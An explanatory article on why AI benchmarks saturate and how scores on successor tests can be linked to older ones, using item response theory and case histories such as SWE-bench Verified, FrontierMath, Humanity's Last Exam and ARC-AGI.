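# Benchmark saturation and the linking of new AI benchmarks to old ones

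## Why a benchmark stops measuring, and why its successor starts a new scale

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark results when they release a model, and governments and companies use them to decide what to regulate or deploy. Benchmarks also supply much of the evidence on how fast AI is improving. But as models improve, a test becomes too easy to separate the best of them, and researchers replace it with a harder one. The new test has different questions, so its percentage scores are on a different scale, and there is no obvious way to combine them with the old scores into a single record of progress.

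### Scores and their limits

Evaluators separately mark each question or task, called an item, usually as right or wrong. The score is the share of items the model gets right, so it cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, however weak or strong the model is.

A benchmark's usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%, and that blind guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%. The ceiling is the highest score attainable in practice, and the floor is the score of a model that can do none of the items. For example, if 25 items in a 500-item test have a wrong answer key, a flawless model scores 95%, and a model that scores 94% has solved 470 of the 475 sound items, or 98.9%.

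A score also depends on more than the model. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats a score as an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together, so the benchmark version, prompts, computing budget and marking procedure all affect it. Researchers call the software, prompts, tools and budget they use to run a model the harness, and changing it can change the score even if the model stays the same.

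In its *New Report* (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Claims about progress generally concern the second, which is less certain because a different sample of questions would have produced a somewhat different score.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and evaluators can no longer reliably tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions and found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined. If the leading models bunch together at 40%, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again. The paper also rejects the common shorthand that a benchmark is finished once models match people, because models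 can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

### The curve behind the score

Why scores bunch near the ceiling is easiest to see with a model from educational testing called item response theory (IRT), which predicts success on an item from the strength of the test taker and the properties of the item. In its common two-parameter form, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the probability of a correct answer is

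P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, its position on the scale that the method estimates. Researchers who work on AI benchmarks often call this "capability". The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals b has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point. When a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three units above. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

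Guessing raises the lower end of the curve. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the three-parameter version, which adds a floor c equal to the success rate of a pure guesser. The curve then rises from c to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, and the difficulty is the point where it is halfway between c and 1.

The curve becomes a straight line when probabilities are converted to logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 95% has 2.9 and 99% has 4.6. Ignoring guessing, the logit of P(correct) is a(θ − b), so with a = 1 a gain of one unit in ability is a gain of one logit anywhere on the curve, although in percentage points it may be large or tiny depending on the starting probability.

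An item is most informative about models whose ability lies near its difficulty. Its information, a²P(1−P), determines how precisely we can estimate a model's ability from its answer, and peaks where P is 50%. For a = 1 the peak is 0.25. For a model three logits above the difficulty, the value is 0.045, less than a fifth as much, because a correct answer was already expected and so adds little information about the model's ability. To illustrate this, Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability rises steadily during training and calculated which items in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, were most informative at each stage. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end, with little overlap between the two sets.

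The same curve can describe a whole benchmark. Ho and colleagues fit one S-curve to each benchmark's overall scores. Each curve has a difficulty, which is the ability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope, which reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower curve and covers a broader range of models, but fewer of its tasks are well matched to any one model. Treating ability as a single number is a strong simplification, but it is enough to show the problem.

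### One logit of progress on a 500-item test

Suppose a benchmark has 500 equally difficult items, all with a discrimination of 1, and none is faulty or can be answered correctly by guessing. If a developer releases a model exactly one logit better than its last, the expected increase in score depends entirely on how high the old model already scored.

| Old model's score | New model's score | Gain in points | Additional items right | Standard error of the old model's ability, in logits | Gain divided by the standard error of the difference |
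|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 116 | 0.09 | 7.4 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 16 | 0.21 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

The improvement is identical in all three rows. In the first it is unmistakable. In the last it amounts to three questions.

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is 1/√(np(1−p)), where n is the number of items and p is the expected score. As the score approaches 100%, p(1−p) shrinks toward zero and the error grows, so it is five times as large at 99% as at 50%. The final column compares the one-logit gain with the combined error of the two models. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it exceeds about two standard errors, and a one-logit gain at 99% is smaller than that.

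The error in percentage points moves in the opposite direction, falling from 2.2 points at 50% to 1.0 at 95% and 0.4 at 99%. High scores are therefore more precise as percentages but less precise as measures of ability, because a percentage point near the ceiling corresponds to far more ability than a point in the middle. For a score of 90% on 100 observations, Winsteps' *Standard errors*, a help page for a program that fits models of this kind, gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 6 points and a standard error of 0.33 logits.

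More items would help, but the number needed rises steeply as the success rate approaches 100%. A table in *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules* shows that a standard error of 0.1 logits requires 400 items when the test taker succeeds on half of them, and 477 when the success rate is 70%. Applying the same formula to higher success rates gives about 2,100 items at 95% and about 10,100 at 99%. Writing harder questions usually takes less work than adding that many items.

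Changing the scale does not solve the problem either. Plotting saturated scores in logits makes the differences look bigger, but it magnifies the chance errors too. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) tested whether a scale with fixed ends would measure strong test takers on an easy test better than the open-ended IRT scale does. In its simulation, the items stayed fixed while the average ability of the test takers rose, until a quarter of them answered everything correctly. The number of distinct ability estimates among the top fifth fell from about 370 to about 43, with almost the same drop on both scales. Test takers with perfect scores supply identical data, so no formula can rank them. A perfect score has no finite value on the logit scale, so it puts a lower limit on ability but no upper limit.

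Real benchmarks are less tidy than this example, with items that differ in difficulty. The total score does not show whether the last few percent consist of hard questions that still separate strong models or faulty ones that never will.

### The same problem at the floor

Replacing a test that has become too easy with a much harder one can also hide improvement, because the S-curve is as flat at the bottom as at the top. A model that improves by one logit from a score of 1% reaches 2.7%. On 500 items, it goes from 5 right answers to 13, a difference of about two standard errors. If the items have four options and the model guesses when it does not know, the same improvement raises its score from 25.8% to 27.0%. That is less than half a standard error, which is too small to detect in practice.

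A benchmark hard enough for the next generation of models tends to provide very little information about the previous one. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. At the other extreme, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both be likely to get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older commonsense test. They also note that the fit tends to overestimate a new benchmark's difficulty when almost every model tested so far sits on the flat lower part of the curve.

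The two flat ends limit the overlap between an old test and its successor. Suppose a test measures acceptably between scores of 5% and 95%. If its items are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, the window of abilities it can measure is 5.9 logits wide. If the successor is four logits harder, the two windows overlap by 1.9 logits, and only models in that overlap have useful scores on both tests. If it is six logits harder, the windows don't overlap. Items of mixed difficulty widen the windows, but a harder successor will still last longer and have fewer models linking it to the old test.

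Reporting habits reduce the overlap further. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that recent reports favour newer and harder tests. It found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems. Developers may leave out a result because the test is saturated, or because of cost or positioning. In each case, an analyst who later wants to compare model generations lacks a score that would have been easy to obtain at the time.

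### The linking problem

Suppose that model A scores 90% on the old test and that model B, released a year later, scores 30% on the new one. How much better is B? The two percentages have no common unit, and converting them to logits does not create one. With discriminations of 1, model A lies 2.2 logits above the difficulty of the old test, while B lies 0.85 logits below the difficulty of the new one. The lead of B over A is therefore

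(difficulty of new test − difficulty of old test) − 3.04 logits

The scores give only the 3.04. If the new test is five logits harder than the old one, B is ahead by almost two logits. If it is three logits harder, the models are about level, and if it is only two logits harder, B is weaker.

The discriminations are also unknown, because a unit of ability on one test may not match a unit on the other. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that the choice of scale is arbitrary for a quantity that nobody observes directly. Ho and colleagues' model, for example, fit the data equally well after any shift or stretch of the whole scale, so they fixed the scale by convention, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. Such a convention works for benchmarks that overlapping results already link, but it can't connect two tests that were scaled separately.

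Estimating the missing difference in difficulty requires something common to both tests, either a model that researchers run on both or an anchor item that the designers keep in both. If a third model scores 90% on the old test and 10% on the new, the new test is 4.4 logits harder and B leads A by about 1.4 logits. This estimate is less precise when the third model's scores are close to 0% or 100%. If it had scored 99% and 1%, on 500 items each, the estimated difference in difficulty would have a standard error of 0.64 logits and a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.25 logits. Testing specialists call this extra uncertainty linking error, and it affects every comparison across the link, however precisely evaluators measured A and B.

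In the National Research Council's *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), linking is the general name for methods that relate scores on one test to scores on another. Equating is the strictest kind. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) reserves that term for alternate forms of the same test whose scores are interchangeable after adjustment. A successor benchmark is harder by design and often differs in content, so its scores cannot be equated with those on the old benchmark. The realistic aim for AI benchmarks is therefore a weaker link with a known error.

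## Surveys of many benchmarks: how common saturation is and what predicts it

Any fixed test saturates if models keep improving. Two research teams, one in 2022 and one in 2026, collected published scores for many benchmarks to try to find out how many of the benchmarks in use had already saturated and whether some designs last longer than others. The teams define saturation differently, so their figures cannot be compared to see whether saturation has become more common.

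### The shape of record scores up to 2022

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a large public repository of benchmark results. They traced how each benchmark's record, meaning the best score published to date, changed over time.

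They described three patterns. In continuous growth, the record rises steadily for years, as it did on the image classification test ImageNet. In saturation or stagnation, it climbs early and then stops. In stagnation followed by a burst, it barely moves for a long time and then jumps, which may reflect a late breakthrough on that kind of task. An algorithm that groups curves by shape sorted 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks into three clusters that resemble these patterns. Continuous growth accounted for 460 curves (43%), saturation or stagnation for 378 (35%), and stagnation followed by a burst for 241 (22%).

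The 35% is not a saturation rate, because the analysis included only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, and just 17% of the benchmarks had such a curve. A curve can also flatten because scores reached the ceiling, methods stopped improving, or researchers lost interest. Loss of interest is a serious possibility, because only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets first used in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

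Ott and colleagues had no reliable floors and ceilings for most benchmarks, so they measured each improvement against the total improvement so far:

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

This makes very different tests comparable, but it hides how close the scores are to 100%. For example, a record that goes from 40% to 50% to 52% gives values of 0.83 and 0.17, and so does one that goes from 40% to 90% to 100%, although only the second has reached the maximum score.

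Gaps in the repository can also make progress look slower than it was, and if later records are missing, a benchmark that was still improving looks stalled. To estimate the gaps, Ott and colleagues took 20 datasets and checked a random sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited them. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers in total. Papers With Code had records from 95, or about a third. Since the estimate rests on 14 papers, the true coverage could be from about a fifth to just over a half.

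### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues instead looked at how close together the best models now score, ignoring each benchmark's history. They released a first version of the paper in February 2026 and a revised version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in June.

The team reviewed 61 documents that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. These mentioned 190 benchmarks. The team kept text-only benchmarks that had public documentation, clear scoring and a usable leaderboard, and generally required each one to appear in at least five of the documents. They then added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual benchmarks, for a total of 60. The results therefore describe prominent benchmarks that developers tend to report, which may saturate faster or slower than the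 thousands of less popular ones.

For each benchmark they took the scores of the top five models and calculated a saturation index, S, from the highest score s₁, the fifth-highest score s₅ and the number of items n:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the first and fifth models, measured in standard errors. If the five models are tied, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap widens, S falls toward 0. The paper calls saturation "very high" if S is at least 0.9, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, and "very low" below that.

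On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high category.

### How the index counts items

The formula divides by √n, whereas an ordinary standard error would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root to keep the number of items from dominating the result, so a test with 2,500 items counts as if it had only 50.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%. With an effective sample of 50, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 percentage points, so R is 0.35 and S is about 0.88, which is high saturation. With the full 2,500 items, the same scores give a standard error of only 0.8 points, so R is 2.5 and S is about 0.002, which is very low saturation. The two-point gap amounts to 50 of the 2,500 questions, a difference that researchers would usually accept as real.

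The June version gives detailed figures for five benchmarks. MATH-500 tests mathematics, LiveCodeBench tests programming, LiveBench is a broad test with regularly updated questions, TruthfulQA tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions. The last column below shows the index recalculated from those figures with n in place of √n.

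| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published S | S with the full item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (high) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.001 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.001 (very low) |

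All five change category. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change for the whole sample, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Using the full count can only lower S, so fewer than 29 benchmarks would probably qualify as highly saturated.

However, the full count isn't clearly the better choice. It allows for chance in which questions are in the test, but not for differences in prompts, harnesses or marking, which can also change the order of the models. The square root allows roughly for this noise, but it is a default setting, not an estimate of the noise. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, which usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between them, because both models answer the same questions. A better estimate would need repeated runs and each model's answers to individual items, and a list of top scores includes neither.

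The square root makes the test for saturation very lenient. A benchmark with 2,500 items can count as highly saturated even when its top five models are up to 4.2 ordinary standard errors apart. The figure of 29 is best read as the number of benchmarks on which the leading models score close together, under a loose definition of closeness.

### Crowding below the ceiling

The index covers only half of Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation. It measures how close the top models' scores are to each other, but not whether they are near the ceiling. The true ceiling is usually unknown, so the paper substitutes the best score so far, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition.

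For example, LiveBench has the highest index of the five in the table, 0.99, but the top models score only about 79% on it. The paper describes this as stagnation, not completion of the task, yet LiveBench still falls in the very high category and so is one of the 29.

The same thing can happen on a test that is far too hard. If the best model scores 5% on a new 300-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 2%, S is 0.79, which counts as high saturation even though the models solve few of the items.

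In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, as an example of stagnation that a change in model design can end. The distinction matters for linking because a stagnated benchmark can still measure later, stronger models, and so could connect them to older ones.

Benchmark scores may also crowd together partly because the leading models have become closer in ability. Evidence for this comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the top four models were about 97 rating points apart in the previous year's report and fewer than 25 apart in March 2026. Arena ratings have no maximum, so a ceiling cannot explain the narrowing.

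### Age and the number of items

Age and test size predicted the index most consistently in Akhtar and colleagues' study, but the evidence for both is weaker than it first appears.

In the February version, 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average saturation index rose from 0.51 to 0.60 between these groups. The trend was not statistically significant, and with 60 benchmarks divided into three age groups, the difference amounts to only a few benchmarks. Age was a clearer predictor in a regression that also accounted for test size, popularity, design and known faults. The regression fitted the data closely, with an R² of 0.88, but because it used nine kinds of predictor on only 60 benchmarks, it could still predict new cases poorly.

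The youngest group may be more informative than the trend, because if more than 40% of benchmarks are already crowded within two years, age is not a safe guide to when a test needs replacing. However, the index does not distinguish saturated tests from those that have stagnated or are too hard, so some of these young tests may not be saturated.

Stanford HAI's report is inconsistent about how quickly benchmarks saturate. Its highlights describe tests meant to last for years as saturated "in months", while its main text says that harder tests often remain useful for only a few years. Neither is a measured average. The accompanying chart plots the best score each year on 11 well-known benchmarks as a percentage of human performance, which shows when models pass people but doesn't show when a test stops separating the best models. The report also notes that leading models gained 30 percentage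 points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year, so even a test designed to be very hard can quickly lose much of its room for improvement.

The finding that larger tests are less saturated is partly a result of the formula for the saturation index, S. If the top scores are 92% and 90%, S is 0.95 for a test with 500 items, 0.88 for 2,500 and 0.78 for 10,000. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, so the relationship is not meaningless. But the regression cannot show that they last longer in any other sense, because S is itself calculated from the number of items.

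### Private tests, answer formats and expert authors

Akhtar and colleagues also compared benchmarks with different designs. The group sizes and ages below are from the February version, except for private tests, whose count the June version revised from eight to four.

| Property | Groups | Result | Difference in age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to test questions | 56 public, 4 private | No reliable difference | Similar |
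| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference | Similar |
| Question templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference (p = 0.10) | Not given |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated | English-only older, 48.9 months against 32.9 |
| Documented faults | 40 with, 20 without | Those with faults more saturated | Those with faults older, 51.5 months against 30.9 |
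| Authors of the questions | Experts, crowd workers, AI models or a mixture | Expert-written tests less saturated | Crowdsourced tests older |

The conference slides list private test sets among the measures that do not prevent saturation. This is the most surprising result, because public questions can end up in training data, and a model that has seen the answers should score higher, so public tests should saturate sooner. The paper cites an estimate that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

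The study shows that private benchmarks can saturate, but four of them are too few to show that privacy makes no difference to how long a benchmark lasts. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, the result would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. By a simple count, four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would include no highly saturated ones about 6% of the time.

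The comparison of answer formats is more convincing because its groups are much larger and similar in age. Open-ended benchmarks showed no sign of lasting longer than multiple-choice ones, even though multiple-choice questions let models guess or eliminate wrong answers. About 30 benchmarks in each group is too few to rule out a modest benefit. The same applies to templates, which generate many questions from a fixed pattern and could make a test easier to learn.

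Age could instead explain why saturation is linked to language and documented faults. Multilingual tests were on average 16 months younger, so they have had less time to saturate. Researchers have also had more time to find faults in older benchmarks. The paper suggests that faults might contribute to saturation by giving models shortcuts, but notes that its data cannot show whether faults lead to saturation or the reverse.

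Having experts write the questions is the most promising design choice for resisting saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and that some, including ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the top models in their data. But benchmarks with different types of authors differed significantly in age overall, and experts may write harder questions. The researchers recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper, which could help test whether difficulty explains the result, but the February version does not list that score among the regression's predictors. Benchmarks that start out hard can still saturate. In the 2021 paper that introduced MATH-500's questions, the best score was 6.9%, while the top five models in the survey all scored above 98% on MATH-500.

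### Why leaderboard snapshots do not settle the causes

The 2026 survey compares different benchmarks at one point in time rather than following individual benchmarks as they age, so its age effect could reflect several processes.

Akhtar and colleagues favour exposure as the explanation for why older benchmarks are more saturated. As a benchmark becomes established, developers repeatedly adjust their models to do well on it, and its questions or close copies find their way into training data. Scores then converge near the top without an equal improvement in the underlying skill. But a test of fixed difficulty also saturates if models become more capable, even when no developer has trained on it. Under either explanation, older tests would be more saturated, so data from a single point in time can't distinguish them. The lack of a clear link with popularity doesn't settle the matter either,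 because the correlation between citations and saturation after adjustment for age was 0.22 (p = 0.12), which is compatible with no effect or a moderate one.

The selection of benchmarks could also bias the results. Developers had largely stopped reporting some older tests before 2022, perhaps because they were saturated, and the requirement of five appearances tends to exclude them. This would make old benchmarks look more durable than they are. Many leaderboards are also out of date, so newer models may have long overtaken the top five listed for an old test. Different leaderboards for the same benchmark may use different prompts or marking rules. The gap between first and fifth place also depends on the number of entries, and will usually be smaller among 200 models than among 20.

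Separating these causes requires different data. Researchers can tell exposure from real ability by running the same models on the old questions and on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. They need to follow each benchmark from its release to tell the effects of age from those of design, recording which models developers tested, how they ran them and what changed when a replacement appeared.

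## Histories of single benchmarks: what changed when each was replaced

Nobody has kept records of what changed at each replacement for benchmarks in general, but a few famous tests have histories detailed enough to follow. Besides making the questions harder, the replacement usually changed something else, often the answer format, the marking or the harness. An analyst who sees scores fall from 90% on the old test to 40% on the new one therefore can't attribute the whole drop to harder questions.

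### GLUE and MMLU

GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, appeared in 2018, and models passed its human score about a year later. Its successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), has eight tasks. Two of them come from GLUE, one in a new form. The headline score on each benchmark is an average over all its tasks, so linking the two benchmarks through their shared tasks requires the scores on those separate tasks.

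MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, in 2024. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) added questions that need more reasoning and offered up to ten answer options instead of four. The extra options alone lower scores. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten. The team also removed questions that most of eight models answered correctly. They ran the same models on both tests, so scores on the two can be linked numerically.

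MMLU-Pro lasted less than two years as a test of the best models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and averages the results into an index, dropped it in January 2026. By then scores had reached 90.1%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

### SWE-bench and the false ceiling

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, and grades each fix by running the project's own tests. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 of the original tasks that professional developers had checked. Anyone with a model's task-by-task results on the original can therefore calculate its score on Verified. This makes the two benchmarks the easiest to link of those described here, as long as the harness stays the same.

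OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company had audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that models often failed. It judged that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit in July.

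The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, so it represents 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, or lower if the other 362 tasks also contain faults. Serious faults should be rarer among those 362, because models often solved them.

Faults make up a growing share of the failures as models improve. Take a test in which 5% of the items are impossible to pass:

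| Share of sound items the model solves | Score | Items failed | Faulty share of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 72% |

An audit of the best models' remaining errors will therefore find many faulty items even in a fairly clean benchmark. Faulty items also keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Between the last two rows, the model's failures on sound items fall by four-fifths, but its score rises by less than eight points and then has almost no room to rise further. Anyone who assumes that 100% is achievable may wrongly conclude that progress has slowed just short of the goal.

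The highest score a model can fairly reach on a programming test is also less certain than the table suggests. A test may, for example, require a function name that the task description never mentions. A good programmer would fail it, but a model that saw the original fix in training could reproduce the name. The total score doesn't show how much faulty tests hide improvement in models that have not seen the answers, or how much exposure raises the scores of models that have.

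### FrontierMath before and after correction

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs the FrontierMath benchmark, whose hardest problems make up Tier 4. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

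Those two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected version, which has 43 problems in Tier 4.

The correction could explain only part of the rise. If a share f of the items is impossible to answer correctly, a model's score is (1 − f) times the share of sound items it solves. In the worst case, 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and each fault made its problem impossible. A score of 5% on the old set would then mean that the model solved 8.6% of the sound problems. If Astra solved 97.6% of the sound problems, it would have scored only 57% on the old set.

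The correction barely matters for the early models but could matter a great deal for the late ones. Even in the worst case, the share of sound problems that the best model solved rose from about 9% to 98% in 14 months. The old scores can't reliably show when the last part of that rise happened, because the flawed problems would have held strong models to similar scores. Many of the errors probably did less damage than the worst case assumes, since a model can sometimes work out what a badly worded question means.

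Epoch AI lists the old and corrected versions as separate benchmarks in the pooled scale it estimates from many tests. This is a sensible precaution because correcting an item can change its difficulty. Items that are the same in both versions can serve as anchors for linking them, but a corrected item is in effect a new one.

### Humanity's Last Exam and questions chosen because models failed them

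*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) describes a different way of making a test hard. The organisers tried each submitted question on leading models of the time and removed those the models answered correctly. The first published scores were below 10%.

The filter makes the test harder for every model, but it lowers scores most for the models used to filter the questions. In the invented example below, the organisers start with 1,000 candidate questions and remove the 300 that model A answers correctly. Model B is as able as A but was not used in the filtering, and model C is a later, stronger model.

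| Model | Right among all 1,000 | Right among the 300 removed | Right among the 700 kept | Score on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, used as the filter | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| B, equally able | 300 | 200 | 100 | 14% |
| C, later and stronger | 500 | 270 | 230 | 33% |

B's fall from 30% to 14% reflects a real increase in the average difficulty of the remaining questions. A's further fall to 0% comes from the selection alone. Plotting A and then C would show a gain of 33 points, although B and C are only 19 points apart on the same test. Part of the first jump in scores after such a benchmark appears is therefore an artefact of the selection.

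In practice A would score slightly above zero, because models don't give the same answers every time. But A would still be a poor choice for linking the final test to an older one. Suppose A and B both score 30% on the older test, and A scores 3% when researchers run it again on the final test. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, A's results imply that the final test is 2.6 logits harder than the older one, while B's imply 0.9. An analyst who relied on A would overestimate the ability of every later model by about 1.7 logits.

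A neutral link between the old and new benchmarks requires models that were not used in the filtering. Even these may not be fully neutral if they share a developer or much of their training data with the filter models, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Filtering out the questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of faulty questions. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so the question stays in. In a pool of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong keys, if the models answer 30% of the sound questions correctly, 715 questions remain and 7% of them are faulty. If the models answer 90% correctly, 145 remain and 34% are faulty. People therefore need to check the remaining questions more carefully when the filter uses better models.

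Humanity's Last Exam now has its own successor. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 53% on the original in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the original in its index with HLE-Diamond, which its *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The 15-point difference reflects both a better model and a different, probably cleaner, set of questions.

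### ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench

In the original ARC-AGI puzzles, a model is given a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids and made the rules harder. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with interactive games that come without instructions, and it scores models on how efficiently they play compared with people. The games require exploration and memory over many moves, so ARC-AGI-3 may measure partly different skills from the first two versions.

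The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has scored some models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, but those results provide little basis for linking the two. On ARC-AGI-1, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 0.37% on the newer test for the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The two models were nearly tied on the old test but about 30 points apart on the new one. Gemini's scores are at the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other, so they give only a very rough idea of the distance between the tests.

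The harness can matter as much as the model. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context (The Next Web, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, 2026). That 37-point gap is larger than the 33-point gap between Opus 5 and Astra on the foundation's comparable figures.

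Whether ARC-AGI-3 saturated within six months therefore depends on which harness counts. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models, and a record of progress should too. The higher score is still evidence of what the model can do with software designed for it. But a chart that joined older models' standard scores to Astra's 99.9% would show gains from the harness as gains in the model.

Terminal-Bench, a test of work carried out through a computer's command line, shows how a change of harness can arrive together with new tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the settings for three versions:

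| Version | Tasks | Harness | Change in limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 44 | Terminus 2 | At most 100 rounds and 1 million input tokens per attempt |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | At most 250 rounds, with no token limit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | New time and computing allowances |

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 89% on version 2.1 of the benchmark. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 49.0% for Opus 5 and 39.9% for Sol. This is weak evidence that the harder tasks separate the two models, because the nine-point gap is only six of 66 tasks, or about one standard error if the two results are independent. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks.

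The drop of 40 to 49 points is far too large to be due to chance, but it has at least two possible causes, the new harness and the new tasks. Running the new harness on the old tasks with the same two models would show how much each contributed.

### An index that changes its own ingredients

Some organisations average several benchmarks into one number, partly so that the failure of any single test matters less. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely quoted example. Artificial Analysis replaces the component benchmarks when they saturate, which changes what the number means.

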